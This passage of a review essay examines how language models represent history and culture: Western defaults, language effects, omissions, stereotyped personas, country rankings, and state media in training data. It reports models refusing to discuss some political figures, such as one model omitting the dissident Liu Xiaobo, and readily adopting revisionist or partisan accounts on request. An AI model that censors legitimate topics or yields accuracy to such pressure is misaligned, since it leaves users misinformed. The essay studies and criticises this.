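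The study also used China in the 1960s to test for Eurocentrism. Celli and Spathoulas treat "growth" as the reading that fits the theory and the view of Chinese historians, on the grounds that a new culture created social cohesion. They treat "crisis" as the Eurocentric reading. GPT-4 and Claude chose growth, while Gemini and all three students, who were Italian, chose crisis.

This is a poor test of cultural bias. The description the raters read mentions economic and educational decline and millions purged or persecuted, which "crisis" naturally describes. In 1981 the Chinese Communist Party itself condemned the Cultural Revolution as a severe setback for the country. The instructions also required growth to follow any decade of crisis. A model that had labelled the 1950s a crisis, as the paper's example does, had to label the 1960s as growth, whatever it had learned about the Cultural Revolution.

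In *A framework for evaluating cultural bias and historical misconceptions in LLMs outputs*, Mak and Luo (2025) compare models using two measures they devised, a Cultural Bias Score and a Historical Misconception Score. They report that Gemini was more biased toward the West, while ChatGPT and Poe gave more balanced accounts. But Poe is a service through which people use many companies' models, so its score depends on which model the tester selected, and the comparison cannot show which developer's model is more Western. Their other main finding, that misconceptions are most common for poorly documented events, is more credible because it fits the results for Guinea.

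### Same facts, different words

A test on Dutch colonial rule in South-East Asia measures framing more closely than any of these studies. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles entirely from memory. For the colonial-rule test, they used GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, told each model to write as a neutral scientific author, a left-leaning one or a conservative one, and counted words associated with particular framings.

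On Dutch colonisation, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation", "plunder" and "dispossession" more often than the conservative articles, by 5.6 per 1,000 words. The conservative articles used words about development more often, by 2.3 per 1,000. Similar differences appeared in articles on the US civil rights movement, but those on ancient Babylon showed no political differences.

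Accuracy hardly varied with the assigned viewpoint. Saeed and Razniewski checked the articles' claims against Wikipedia and, leaving out those it neither supported nor contradicted, calculated the share it supported. For a given model and topic, that share never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points between any two viewpoints. A fact-checker would have rated the articles almost equally, although some were mainly about plunder and others covered more about development. Because the models were told which viewpoint to take, the comparison doesn't establish which vocabulary they favour without such an instruction.

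The models also chose different subjects to write about. On Dutch colonisation, the average overlap between two models' lists of subjects was 0.17, meaning that about one in six of the subjects on their combined list appeared on both. Users of different models may therefore read about different people and places, even if the articles share a tone. Dutch colonisation was also the hardest of the three topics to check. Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted 35.1% of the claims in Llama's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers.

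### Three influences on the same 14 events

Taken separately, these studies support three descriptions of the account models give: a Western one, the one that is standard in the user's language, or whichever one the user wants. These descriptions can be compared directly using Salnikov and colleagues' 14 events between the United States and China, which the same four models judged in English, in Chinese, and in English after being told to answer as a Chinese patriot.

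On average, the models chose China's view 20% of the time in English, 29% in Chinese and 95% with the patriotic instruction. The instruction also affected answers about disputes that did not involve China. On 25 events disputed between the United States and the Soviet Union, GPT-4o-mini chose the Soviet view four times by default and 12 times as a Chinese patriot.

Compliance with the user is therefore by far the strongest of the three influences. Ortu and colleagues' results support this, since failures rose sharply when users asked for revisionist accounts. But compliance matters only when the user has a particular version in mind. A student who asks what happened gets the default account, which favoured the Western side in every model Salnikov and colleagues tested, including the Russian and Chinese ones.

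Language probably matters more in ordinary use than the rise from 20% to 29% suggests. The models in that experiment were given both views before answering, but in Guey and colleagues' study models had to recall the claimants unaided, and they were 37 percentage points more likely to mention Popov when asked in Russian. The effect also depends on how well known each side is. When asked about radio in Russian, models are likely to mention both Popov and Marconi. In other languages, they almost always mention Marconi but mention Popov only about half the time.

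The default view in these tests can thus fairly be called Western, although some of the preferred accounts may also be more accurate. Instructions can change that view. GPT-4o-mini chose the American view for 11 of the 14 events when it had no instructions, and China's view for 13 of them when it was told to answer as a patriot.

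## Which viewpoints are left out, flattened or refused?

Users can ask a model for a view it left out, such as China's view of a dispute, only if they know that view exists. A model can omit or distort a view in four ways. It may leave the view out entirely, for example by describing Brazilian abolition without mentioning the people who escaped from the plantations. It may reduce the view to a stereotype, for example by giving everyone who escaped the same noble, suffering voice. It may refuse to discuss the subject. Or it may create false balance by treating a baseless denial as equal to a documented account.

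### Counting distinct claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) studied omission by counting how many different claims models make about a topic, without first deciding what an answer should include.

The researchers tested 27 models, released between late 2022 and August 2025, on 155 topics. Thirty were general subjects such as slavery and colonialism, and the rest were mostly people and events from 12 countries. The Brazilian topics included Emperor Pedro II and the Revolution of the Ganhadores, an 1857 strike by Black porters in Salvador. Every model received the same 200 English requests about each topic, such as to write an essay. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other. For example, sentences calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory would go in one group,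 however they were worded, and a sentence denying it would go in another.

Wright and colleagues then calculated each model's epistemic diversity, meaning the range of distinct claims it gives on a topic. They used a formula with which ecologists measure the diversity of species:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of distinct claims and $p_i$ is the share of claims that fall into group $i$. The expression in brackets is the entropy, which is highest when all claims are equally common. Its exponential gives an effective number of claims. Four equally common claims score 4. If one claim has a share of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.94 and the score is about 2.6. In the earlier example of Brazilian abolition, a model that credited the princess 90% of the time and the people who ran away 10% of the time would score about 1.4, and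 a model that always credited the princess would score 1.

Comparing the same number of answers from each model would make repetitive models look more varied than they are, because two hundred answers may exhaust what a repetitive model produces on a topic while a more varied model would keep producing new claims. Wright and colleagues therefore used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how complete each sample was, then cut the more complete samples down to match the least complete one.

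Diversity rose over the three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, and GPT-5's answers were more than five times as diverse as GPT-4o's. But no model matched web search results. The first 40 Google results for each topic had an average diversity score of 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples. Retrieval made models' answers more diverse. Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues suspect that this is because large models memorise more and so repeat themselves more.

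The comparison with search describes what users as a group might come across, since few people read 40 pages or ask the same question in 200 ways. The score also counts claims rather than viewpoints. Stating the height of the Berlin Wall, correctly or not, adds a claim but no new viewpoint. Scores for individual countries are therefore hard to interpret. Without retrieval, most countries' topics scored about the same, but those from Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored higher. The models may have had more to draw on for these topics, or they may have made more mistakes.

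For eight countries, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with the Wikipedia articles on each topic in English and in the local language, then calculated the diversity of the claims that matched each version. English Wikipedia's claims were better represented for five countries, and the local-language version's claims were not significantly better represented for any.

The choice of topics probably contributed to this, because every topic had to have a reasonably good English article but not a good local one. The requests were also all in English. Guey and colleagues found that models mention Popov, the Russian radio pioneer, much more often when asked in Russian, so Portuguese requests might have brought out more of what Portuguese Wikipedia contains. Still, the result shows that someone who asks about Brazil in English is more likely to get facts that English speakers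 have already written down.

### Sixteen answers about development

To look for specific omissions, McKenna and Tshuma put four questions about development to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026, including "How can African countries achieve development?" When asked how the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds differ, none of the chatbots mentioned Walter Rodney's theory that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment. Nor did any of them name the Egyptian economist Samir Amin, the Martinican psychiatrist Frantz Fanon or the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe. The Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, whose book *Dead Aid* (2009) attacks foreign aid, appeared in only one of the 16 answers, where Claude cited her just to show that people disagree about aid.

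The answers acknowledged criticism of the usual terms. ChatGPT called "underdeveloped" problematic, but used the same distinction throughout its answer. When asked how aid organisations should work in Africa, all four chatbots recommended local ownership and capacity building. None raised the possibility that aid cannot bring about development at all. The answers therefore omitted a question that Moyo and others consider central, which a list of missing names would not show.

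Four answers to a question are too few to show how common an omission is. None of the four mentioned Rodney's theory, but if they were a random sample, the share of such answers that mention it could still be as high as about 53%, at 95% confidence. Moyo's absence from 15 of the 16 answers is firmer evidence, although only one of the four questions was about aid. The study also doesn't support a ranking of the companies, and McKenna and Tshuma call their findings "analytically suggestive rather than definitive".

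The study also lacks a comparison. McKenna and Tshuma say the answers draw on the frameworks of the World Bank and mainstream development economics, but they do not count how many Western theorists appear in the answers. A short reply to "What do developing countries need?" might not mention any theorists, Western or otherwise. A larger study could count theorists of every origin and include the same questions about Latin America or post-war Europe.

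McKenna and Tshuma infer that models leave out the African tradition because it is too rare in the training data. But they also accept that models can write about African thinkers when asked, so the data must include at least some of this material. Waddington found the same with Indigenous forestry, which the models left out until she asked about it.

### One life story for many people

The rest of McKenna and Tshuma's experiment concerned flattening. They gave the chatbots two story openings, one about someone getting out of bed and the other about someone collecting a school-leaving certificate, with 12 names that suggest different South African communities. The chatbots wrote 96 stories, eight for each name.

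Characters with Black African names mostly lived in townships, the segregated areas where apartheid forced Black South Africans to live, or in similar places. They were poor and drew strength from their families' sacrifices. The fathers of Black male characters were often dead or missing. One ChatGPT character, Mthokozisi Sithole, keeps a notebook of goals that sometimes feel "impossibly big" and whispers encouragement to himself in Zulu. Schalk, whose name is Afrikaans, has a timetable for the coming months that ends with joining the engineering society at university.

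Each of these stories is plausible, because poverty in South Africa still largely follows apartheid's racial divisions. The flattening is visible only when character after character gets the same life. A little information about the user can change the result. ChatGPT first put a character with Sioux McKenna's name in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna logged in to her own account and tried again, the character became a researcher in the South African town of Makhanda, like McKenna herself.

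Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, studied flattening in accounts of real events. They chose 197 events from January 2000 to February 2025 and had GPT-4o describe each one as someone directly affected and as a more distant observer, advocate or official. For the 2019 collapse of an Afghan gold mine, these were a survivor and a government official.

To measure stereotyping, they adapted a method from *CoMPosT* (2023), which defines a caricature as a portrayal that sets its subject apart and exaggerates the features that distinguish it. First, a program distinguished the answers given in character from neutral descriptions of the same events, with 92.3% accuracy for directly affected people and 94.9% for the others. The researchers then had GPT-4o speak as each person without mentioning the event. They used the results to build a scale from language typical of the event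 to language typical of the person, and scored answers closer to the person's end as more exaggerated. They also used a program to estimate the probability that the two accounts of an event contradicted each other.

| Model | Exaggeration, directly affected | Exaggeration, indirectly affected | Average contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.458 | 0.384 | 0.070 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.488 | 0.404 | 0.166 |
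| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.497 | 0.391 | 0.123 |

All three models exaggerated more when speaking as people who were directly affected. Lamia and colleagues describe the effects in Claude and Gemini as comparable to or weaker than those in GPT-4o, but by these averages they were slightly stronger. Most pairs of accounts were compatible, although a few clashed sharply. For instance, GPT-4o, speaking as a victim's relative, said Illinois's governor had erased justice by commuting 167 death sentences in 2003, but it praised his moral courage when speaking as a reform advocate.

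There was no significant difference in any of seven kinds of offensive language, so a filter for insults would not detect this stereotyping. Directly affected people used the passive voice slightly more often on average, but the Afghan miner used the active voice to describe losing friends and escaping, while a North Korean officer said that a missile test "was carried out with precision".

It is less clear that the high scores indicate caricature. A real survivor would also talk more about personal experience than a diplomat would, and Lamia and colleagues did not compare the model's accounts with any real testimony. They also count anyone who controlled an event as directly affected, so the higher average covers the North Korean officer as well as victims like the miner.

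None of the 197 events dates from before 2000, and Lamia and colleagues did not examine minorities separately. Shujaa, Dorleon and Tang (2026), in *How LLMs Handle Cultural Bias*, tested seven models on historical narratives about Asian minorities. They report gender stereotyping, linguistic ethnocentrism (treating one's own language as the standard) and epistemic bias (favouring some traditions of knowledge over others). They are particularly concerned about digital libraries and heritage collections. If a library used a model to describe its documents, readers could encounter a stereotype in the description before opening the source.

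### Ranking the world's countries

Models can flatten places too. For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, most of them asking which of two places had more of some quality. The study compared 197 countries, and some states, cities and neighbourhoods in Brazil, Britain and the United States. The 311 qualities included safety, good bread and stinginess. The model had to name one place, and the researchers asked about each pair twice, once in each order. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if it was rejected both times.

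In the model's answers, France ranked first for artistic people and for bread, while much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked near the bottom for both. Chad ranked last for being "smarter". Within Brazil, São Paulo ranked near the top on that question, far above the northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão. In Rio de Janeiro, London and New York, the model mostly placed beautiful people in whiter or richer neighbourhoods.

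A model can rank a place highly and still flatten its culture. Iran ranked first for poetry, but Kerche and colleagues suggest that the ranking relied on the fame of medieval poets such as Rumi and Hafez and left out more recent and less visible Iranian writing. They call this averaging bias, in which a model reduces many sources to one popular impression. They also describe four other biases. Trope bias repeats a familiar stereotype, such as Costa Rica's reputation for relaxed living. Availability bias favours places with a lot of accessible text, and pattern bias favours common word pairings. Proxy bias replaces a vague quality with something measurable, as when the model may have used the amount of venture capital to rate "entrepreneurial spirit".

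Kerche and colleagues inferred these causes from the rankings and did not test them against the training data or any statistics. The design also hides uncertainty. About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal, most often on insulting questions about ugliness or stupidity. The model could also choose country A over B and B over C without choosing A over C, so a single ranking makes its choices look more consistent than they were.

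A ChatGPT spokesperson made a similar criticism in Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego* (2026), saying that forced-choice prompts and older models do not reflect typical use. The objection is reasonable because Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o stopped ranking nationalities once it could answer "No preference". But when Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT which country was best, without restricting its answer, it discussed several criteria and then still listed only rich, mostly Western countries. That was a single exchange, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

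These results come from a ranking rather than a historical narrative, so they do not establish that a model would write a poor history of Iran. They do suggest checking such a history for omissions. It could praise Persian poetry at length and still leave out six centuries of it by mentioning no Iranian writer after Hafez.

### Who gets a refusal?

Refusals are easier to study because they are visible. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models, most of them from 2024, for information about 2,371 political figures. They analysed 156,486 answers in the six official languages of the United Nations and classed 3.3% as refusals. They call refusals "hard censorship", without assuming that anybody intended to censor.

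The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about figures born in Russia, and both had very high refusal rates in Russian. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many of the other models, including the Chinese model Wenxiaoyan from Baidu, had no clear pattern of this kind.

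The form of a refusal can indicate its source. An error message, or the same text in reply to many questions, suggests a separate filter around the model. When Gemini refused, it mostly returned errors, while GigaChat and YandexGPT often used stock replies. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of a US president, YandexGPT replied that the internet had many sites on the topic and offered a search link. Refusals that vary in wording more likely come from the model's own training. Some of these may be harmless, since a model that has no information about a person should say so. The model that graded the answers also made mistakes, such as counting a Gemini reply as a refusal because it pointed out that there were two famous people called Michael Collins.

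The clearest pattern in these results is that some companies' models avoid domestic politics, and Gemini's filters affected Western politicians most. This does not fit a simple account of Western models silencing the rest of the world. Such avoidance can seriously disadvantage dissidents. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused to discuss Liu Xiaobo, the dissident and Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, and so left him out of its account of China.

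American models also have this problem to some extent. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Noels and colleagues also cite earlier work that found Western models avoided topics banned in China when the prompt was in simplified characters (used in mainland China), but not when it was in traditional characters (standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong).

Noels and colleagues also looked for "soft censorship", in which a model answers but leaves out something important. They used another model to check whether each description credited or accused the person in relation to international crimes, human rights and the UN's development goals. If at least 80% of models mentioned a particular crime, for example, they counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. In English, GPT-4o left out at least one such crime for 9% of the 310 figures from "other developed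 countries" for whom the models agreed on an accusation.

The method is less reliable when answers are short or the models disagree. Claude, YandexGPT and Wenxiaoyan had some of the highest omission rates, but they also wrote shorter answers. For figures born in China, the models agreed on at least one crime in only nine of 57 cases, which leaves little to measure. More importantly for the critics' claim, the method decides what an answer should contain by looking at the answers of a mostly Western group of models. If all of them leave something out, as all four chatbots left out Rodney's theory, the method records no omission.

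### Does every excluded view deserve a place?

People who deny atrocities also describe themselves as dissenters. Holocaust deniers call their work revisionism and can present historians' rejection of it as the suppression of an unpopular view. If every missing view counted as a loss, a model that never repeated their claims would be marginalising them. Wright and colleagues' measure has the same problem, because a denial added to some answers about the Holocaust would count as a distinct claim and could raise the score.

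Including denial for the sake of fairness produces false balance. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), false balance often begins with journalists' well-meant wish to present both sides and let readers decide. That approach works for opinions and interpretations, which may have no correct answer, but not for verifiable facts. Models seem more prone to false balance than to outright denial, which was rare in Ortu and colleagues' results for neutral prompts.

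False balance also harms the people whose history is in question. Altanian, in *Genocide Denial as Testimonial Oppression*, argues that systematic denial wrongs later members of the victim group as well as survivors. She draws on the philosopher Kristie Dotson's idea of testimonial smothering, in which people cut short their testimony because they expect their audience not to take it in. If Altanian is right, presenting denial beside survivors' accounts may mean that readers hear from fewer people, because some will stop speaking.

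Rejecting everything called revisionist would be no better, because all historians who do research revise earlier beliefs, as *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism* points out. An essay from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency, traces the practice to Herodotus and adds that revision has helped conservative arguments as often as liberal ones. *Revisionism in the Twentieth Century* (2008) warns that confusing critical history with denial harms historians and can serve the deniers. If both are called revisionist, a denier can claim the standing of a historian.

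Encyclopedias deal with the problem through rules about proportion. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares Wikipedia with an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, adapts Wikipedia's rules to define neutrality. A neutral article presents all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, without exaggerating fringe views or stating seriously contested claims as facts. This rule would keep out Holocaust denial, but it leaves open how to decide which views are significant. If that depends on how many published sources support a view, the rule will reproduce the imbalance in who got to publish.

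*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) acknowledges that people may disagree about who counts as a side. It adds that Wikipedia's editors already face this problem when they exclude a position as fringe, and that AI systems face a harder version because they must respond to whatever users ask.

Evidence is a better basis than popularity for deciding which accounts belong in an answer. A tester can first separate an account's factual claims from its interpretation. The factual claims should fit the surviving evidence at least as well as the standard account does, without relying on invented documents or dismissing large bodies of testimony as lies. The interpretation should start from facts that pass this check and be held by a people or a serious school of scholars. If an account meets both conditions, leaving it out of a relevant answer is a loss. If its factual claims fail,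 a model can still explain who holds the view and why, but should not present it as a rival account of what happened.

Rodney's theory passes the test because colonial powers did extract wealth from Africa. Economists disagree about how much of the continent's poverty this explains, but that is a disagreement about interpretation. The Soviet description of Kyshtym as a small industrial accident fails because it cannot account for the radiation that spread over nearby villages. Both parts of the test apply to the events of 1922 in Asia Minor. Describing them as a Greek catastrophe or a Turkish victory is an interpretation, and a full answer should include both. Who set fire to Smyrna is a question of fact, so an answer should state how strong the evidence is for each account instead of only reporting that Greeks and Turks disagree.

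A tester must also apply the same standard whichever people suffered and whichever state denies the atrocities. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of how chatbots described Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, found that the moral comments in their answers varied with the language of the question. Bing Chat added moral comments to more than 60% of its answers about atrocities against Ukrainians when asked in Ukrainian, but to none when asked in English. Google's Bard added them to over 80% of its English answers about specific atrocities against Poles, and about a quarter as often in Russian. A reader comparing the answers could conclude that some victims mattered more than others, although leaving out a moral comment is not denial and both chatbots have since been replaced.

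The test must not require written proof, because some accounts have none through no fault of the people who tell them. What Melo's mother remembers about the licuri palm passes because nothing in the archives contradicts it, even though nobody wrote it down at the time. If the test required documents, Rui Barbosa's order to burn the records of slavery would count against the descendants of the people those records described.

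## Is the training text the cause?

When a model's answer credits Princess Isabel with ending slavery in Brazil, the cause could be the text the model learned from, as critics say. It could also be the people who rated its answers, the company's rules, the language of the question or the design of the test. These explanations overlap, since a company's outlook affects both the text it collects and how it tunes a model, but each leads to a different prediction.

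| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The lean exists before post-training, and changes when the developer changes the corpus |
| Post-training | The lean appears or grows after tuning, although the corpus stays the same |
| The developer's outlook | Models from different companies or countries answer the same question differently in the same language |
| The language of the question | One model gives different accounts in different languages |
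| The test itself | The lean shrinks or vanishes when the tester changes the format |

The language of a question only partly explains a model's answer. If a model praises a government more in Chinese than in English, it must have learned to do so, either from Chinese text or from post-training that worked differently in Chinese. The test itself can also mislead, as Khan and colleagues showed with GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities.

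### From a government's script to a model's answer

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to trace text from its source to a model's answers. Its six linked studies focus on Chinese state media. China suited this work because its government sends newspapers scripts to print, which makes official wording unusually easy to trace.

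They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed such scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. To compare two documents, they counted every sequence of five words in each and calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_g a_g b_g}{\sqrt{\sum_g a_g^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g b_g^2}}$$

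where $a_g$ and $b_g$ are the numbers of times sequence $g$ appears in the two documents. If each document contains 100 different sequences once, and they share 20, the score is 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One thought that 85.6% of them involved copying, and the other 94.8%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of this material by blocking official websites. Waight and colleagues note that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but they identified the matches by copied wording and the Wikipedia pages by web address. When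 they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

To test whether commercial models had learned from such text, the researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave models the first half of each and checked whether they produced the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. By the researchers' measure, the state phrases were less predictable than the others, so the models had probably seen this text in training rather than guessed the endings. This does not show that the text affected their answers about politics.

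Waight and colleagues tested that effect directly. They took Llama 2 13B, whose training data included very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary web pages. They gave every version the same post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. A model judge compared each answer with one from a version trained without the extra Chinese text.

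After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, the judge rated the new version's answer as more favourable to China's government than the original's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. All three sets of documents raised the figure, but scripted news raised it most, so neither language nor topic accounts for the whole effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original version answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is democratic, while after training on 64,000 ordinary web pages it still answered that China is autocratic. The effect extended to questions in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese, and more weakly to questions in English.

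One of the paper's reviewers objected that commercial training is very different, because companies mix government text with neutral and hostile material, whereas this small model was given almost nothing but propaganda. Waight and colleagues replied that state-coordinated text makes up a large share of the political material in an open corpus, but they accepted that outsiders cannot reproduce commercial training. The order of the text also matters, because models tend to retain best what they learned last, and the Chinese articles came at the end of pretraining. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such text can shift a model's answers, but it cannot be used to estimate reliably how much the text has shifted ChatGPT's.

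The same effect appeared in Llama 3.1, a newer model. It weakened when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that post-training can offset some of what a model learns from its corpus.

### What commercial models do in other languages

If commercial models learned from this material, they should favour China's government more when asked in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and had nine research assistants judge which was more favourable. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries' politics, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

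With model judges, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, and was higher for the larger of each company's two models. The result also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, which the researchers took from ChatGPT logs and Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Finally, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press had less freedom, models described the country's government and institutions more favourably in the national language than in English. Where the press was freest, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national language. These results come from older models such as GPT-4o, but their companion website includes replications with newer ones.

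Only the Llama experiment changed the training text and measured the effect. The comparison of Chinese and English varied the language of the question, so it cannot establish why the language matters. Chinese writers may write more favourably about China than English-speaking writers do, whether or not the state instructs them to. Post-training might also reduce criticism more in one language than in the other.

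The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth, in how much text they put online and perhaps in how politely people write about politicians. The pattern held when the researchers compared against Spanish instead of English. It was also specific to questions about the home country, so a general habit of praising governments in some languages is unlikely to explain it. Questions about individual leaders showed much smaller differences, especially for the Claude models, and the researchers attribute this to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians. Post-training may therefore hide an effect of the training text on some questions but not others.

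Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media explains the results of all six studies better than the alternatives do. That is a fair reading of the evidence on whether training text affects political answers, though it doesn't establish how much of the difference between languages comes from state media and how much from everything else people write.

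### Whose dissidents lose out?

These results support the critics' assumption that whoever produces most of the text on a subject influences what models write about it. But here the effect favours the Chinese government's views over those of Chinese dissidents. Someone who asks an American model about China's political system in Chinese tends to get an answer closer to Beijing's account than someone who asks in English.

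Censorship probably adds to the effect, because crawlers cannot collect posts that officials have already deleted. Paywalls may add to it too, because state-owned outlets often publish for free while many independent newspapers charge readers. Some of these newspapers, such as the *New York Times*, are also suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data.

An answer in Chinese can be more favourable than its English counterpart and still be critical, so the finding is compatible with Salnikov and colleagues' result that models mostly preferred the American view of disputes with China in both languages. The finding does complicate the obvious remedy for a Western skew, because a developer who added Chinese web pages at random would also add many documents that repeat official wording. The model might become less Western but also less likely to mention Chinese dissent.

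### Does this apply to Western institutions?

Waight and colleagues did not test whether political text from Western governments or media has a similar effect. Their closest test used childhood vaccination schedules, which vary between countries and which health ministries publish in standard wording. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus at what age a child should receive a particular dose, using the main language of each of 59 countries without naming the country.

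The answers matched the US schedule 64.8% to 77.8% of the time, depending on the model. Some of these answers may also match the local schedule, because many countries use the same timings as the United States. For doses where the local timing differs, the models still gave the American age 50.8% to 68.8% of the time. They gave the local age more often when most of a language's speakers live in one country. The researchers estimated that, for these doses, GPT-4o would give the local age 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time for a country with 98%.

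This is a clear American default, and it often remained when the researchers asked in another language. But they compared ages and did not trace the answers to American documents. A guess of two or four months would often match the US schedule by chance.

They suggest that an institution influences models most when it produces much of the text on a subject, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and mostly confined to one country. English is plentiful in the corpus and written in many countries. A White House statement enters the corpus alongside criticism from American newspapers and commentary from Britain, India and Nigeria. If the researchers are right, it should be harder for a Western government to dominate English text about its own record than for Beijing to dominate Chinese text. The assumptions that still dominate the English text may be the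 ones that Western officials and their Western critics share, which is close to what McKenna and Tshuma object to.

The World Bank might be a partial exception, because it publishes many free reports in a fairly uniform vocabulary. All four of the chatbots McKenna and Tshuma studied recommended "capacity building", a standard term in aid agencies' reports. Researchers could test where that advice comes from by searching a corpus for the Bank's phrases, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese scripts.

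### Does a model know more about cultures that appear more often?

Another way to connect a model's answers with its training text is to count how often each culture appears in that text. This requires a model whose developers have published all their training data. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used a version of OLMo-7B without post-training. The model completed sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures probably likes to eat, 300 times per culture, and did the same for clothing.

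For each dish or garment, they searched the corpus for documents that mentioned it near the name of a culture and were mainly about that culture. They then calculated a contribution score:

$$\text{contribution score} = \frac{\text{documents linking the item to the culture}}{\text{all documents that mention the item}}$$

If one culture's score was far higher than the others', the researchers concluded that the model had memorised the link. Biryani passed this test for India. The model also described people from many cultures eating roast turkey, but roast turkey did not pass the test for any of those cultures.

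The model had memorised more items for cultures that appeared in more training documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It had memorised no garments for 65 of the 110 cultures. Most of its answers were generic, mainly items such as jeans, shirts, chicken and rice. This version had no post-training, so human raters cannot have caused the pattern.

Items from cultures with more coverage also appeared in answers about other cultures. For example, the model associated kimonos with Koreans. Melo's complaint that African American stories overwrite Afro-Brazilian ones describes a similar substitution. But the cultures with the most memorised dishes were Mexico, India, Japan, Morocco and Nigeria, so a model can still learn a good deal about non-Western food from a mostly English corpus. The study is correlational and does not cover history, and a model can learn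 about a famous cuisine from scattered mentions much more easily than it can learn a disputed account of a revolution.

Frequency explains less in Arabic. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, compiled 58,086 names of foods, places, people and other things associated with Arab or Western culture. They placed samples of these names in matching Arabic and English passages and asked models to pick them out. In Arabic, Llama 3.3-70B found 95.6% of Western place names and 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, it found 99.9% and 98.6%. The same model, with the same training, had a gap of 14.9 percentage points in Arabic and 1.3 in English.

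A shortage of text explains at most part of the problem. Accuracy rose at first with how often a name appears in a large web corpus, but it fell again for names that appear more than a million times. Many of these names are also ordinary Arabic words. The Arab dish makloube, for example, shares its spelling with an adjective meaning "flipped", whereas "lasagna" has only one meaning. Models also had more trouble with Arabic names that look like words in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script.

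The way the tokenizer splits text made the problem worse. Models struggled with Arab names that it kept whole, and they struggled more when its Arabic vocabulary was larger. More Arabic text would therefore probably help with rare names but might do little for common, ambiguous ones. Naous and Xu had to estimate frequencies from a public corpus because the developers had not published their training text.

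### The same corpus before and after post-training

The effects of post-training are easier to isolate than those of pretraining, because developers of open models often publish versions from both before and after post-training. Any difference between the two versions must come from post-training.

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared nine versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B from different stages of training. They used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Post-training moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. It did not do so relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany or Australia, so it seems to have favoured a group of countries rather than the United States alone.

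The corpus cannot explain this change, because it was the same before and after post-training. But part of the change may reflect a general improvement in answering survey questions, which models often handle poorly before post-training. The measure is also relative, so it can shift towards American opinion even when the model has not moved away from Nigerian opinion.

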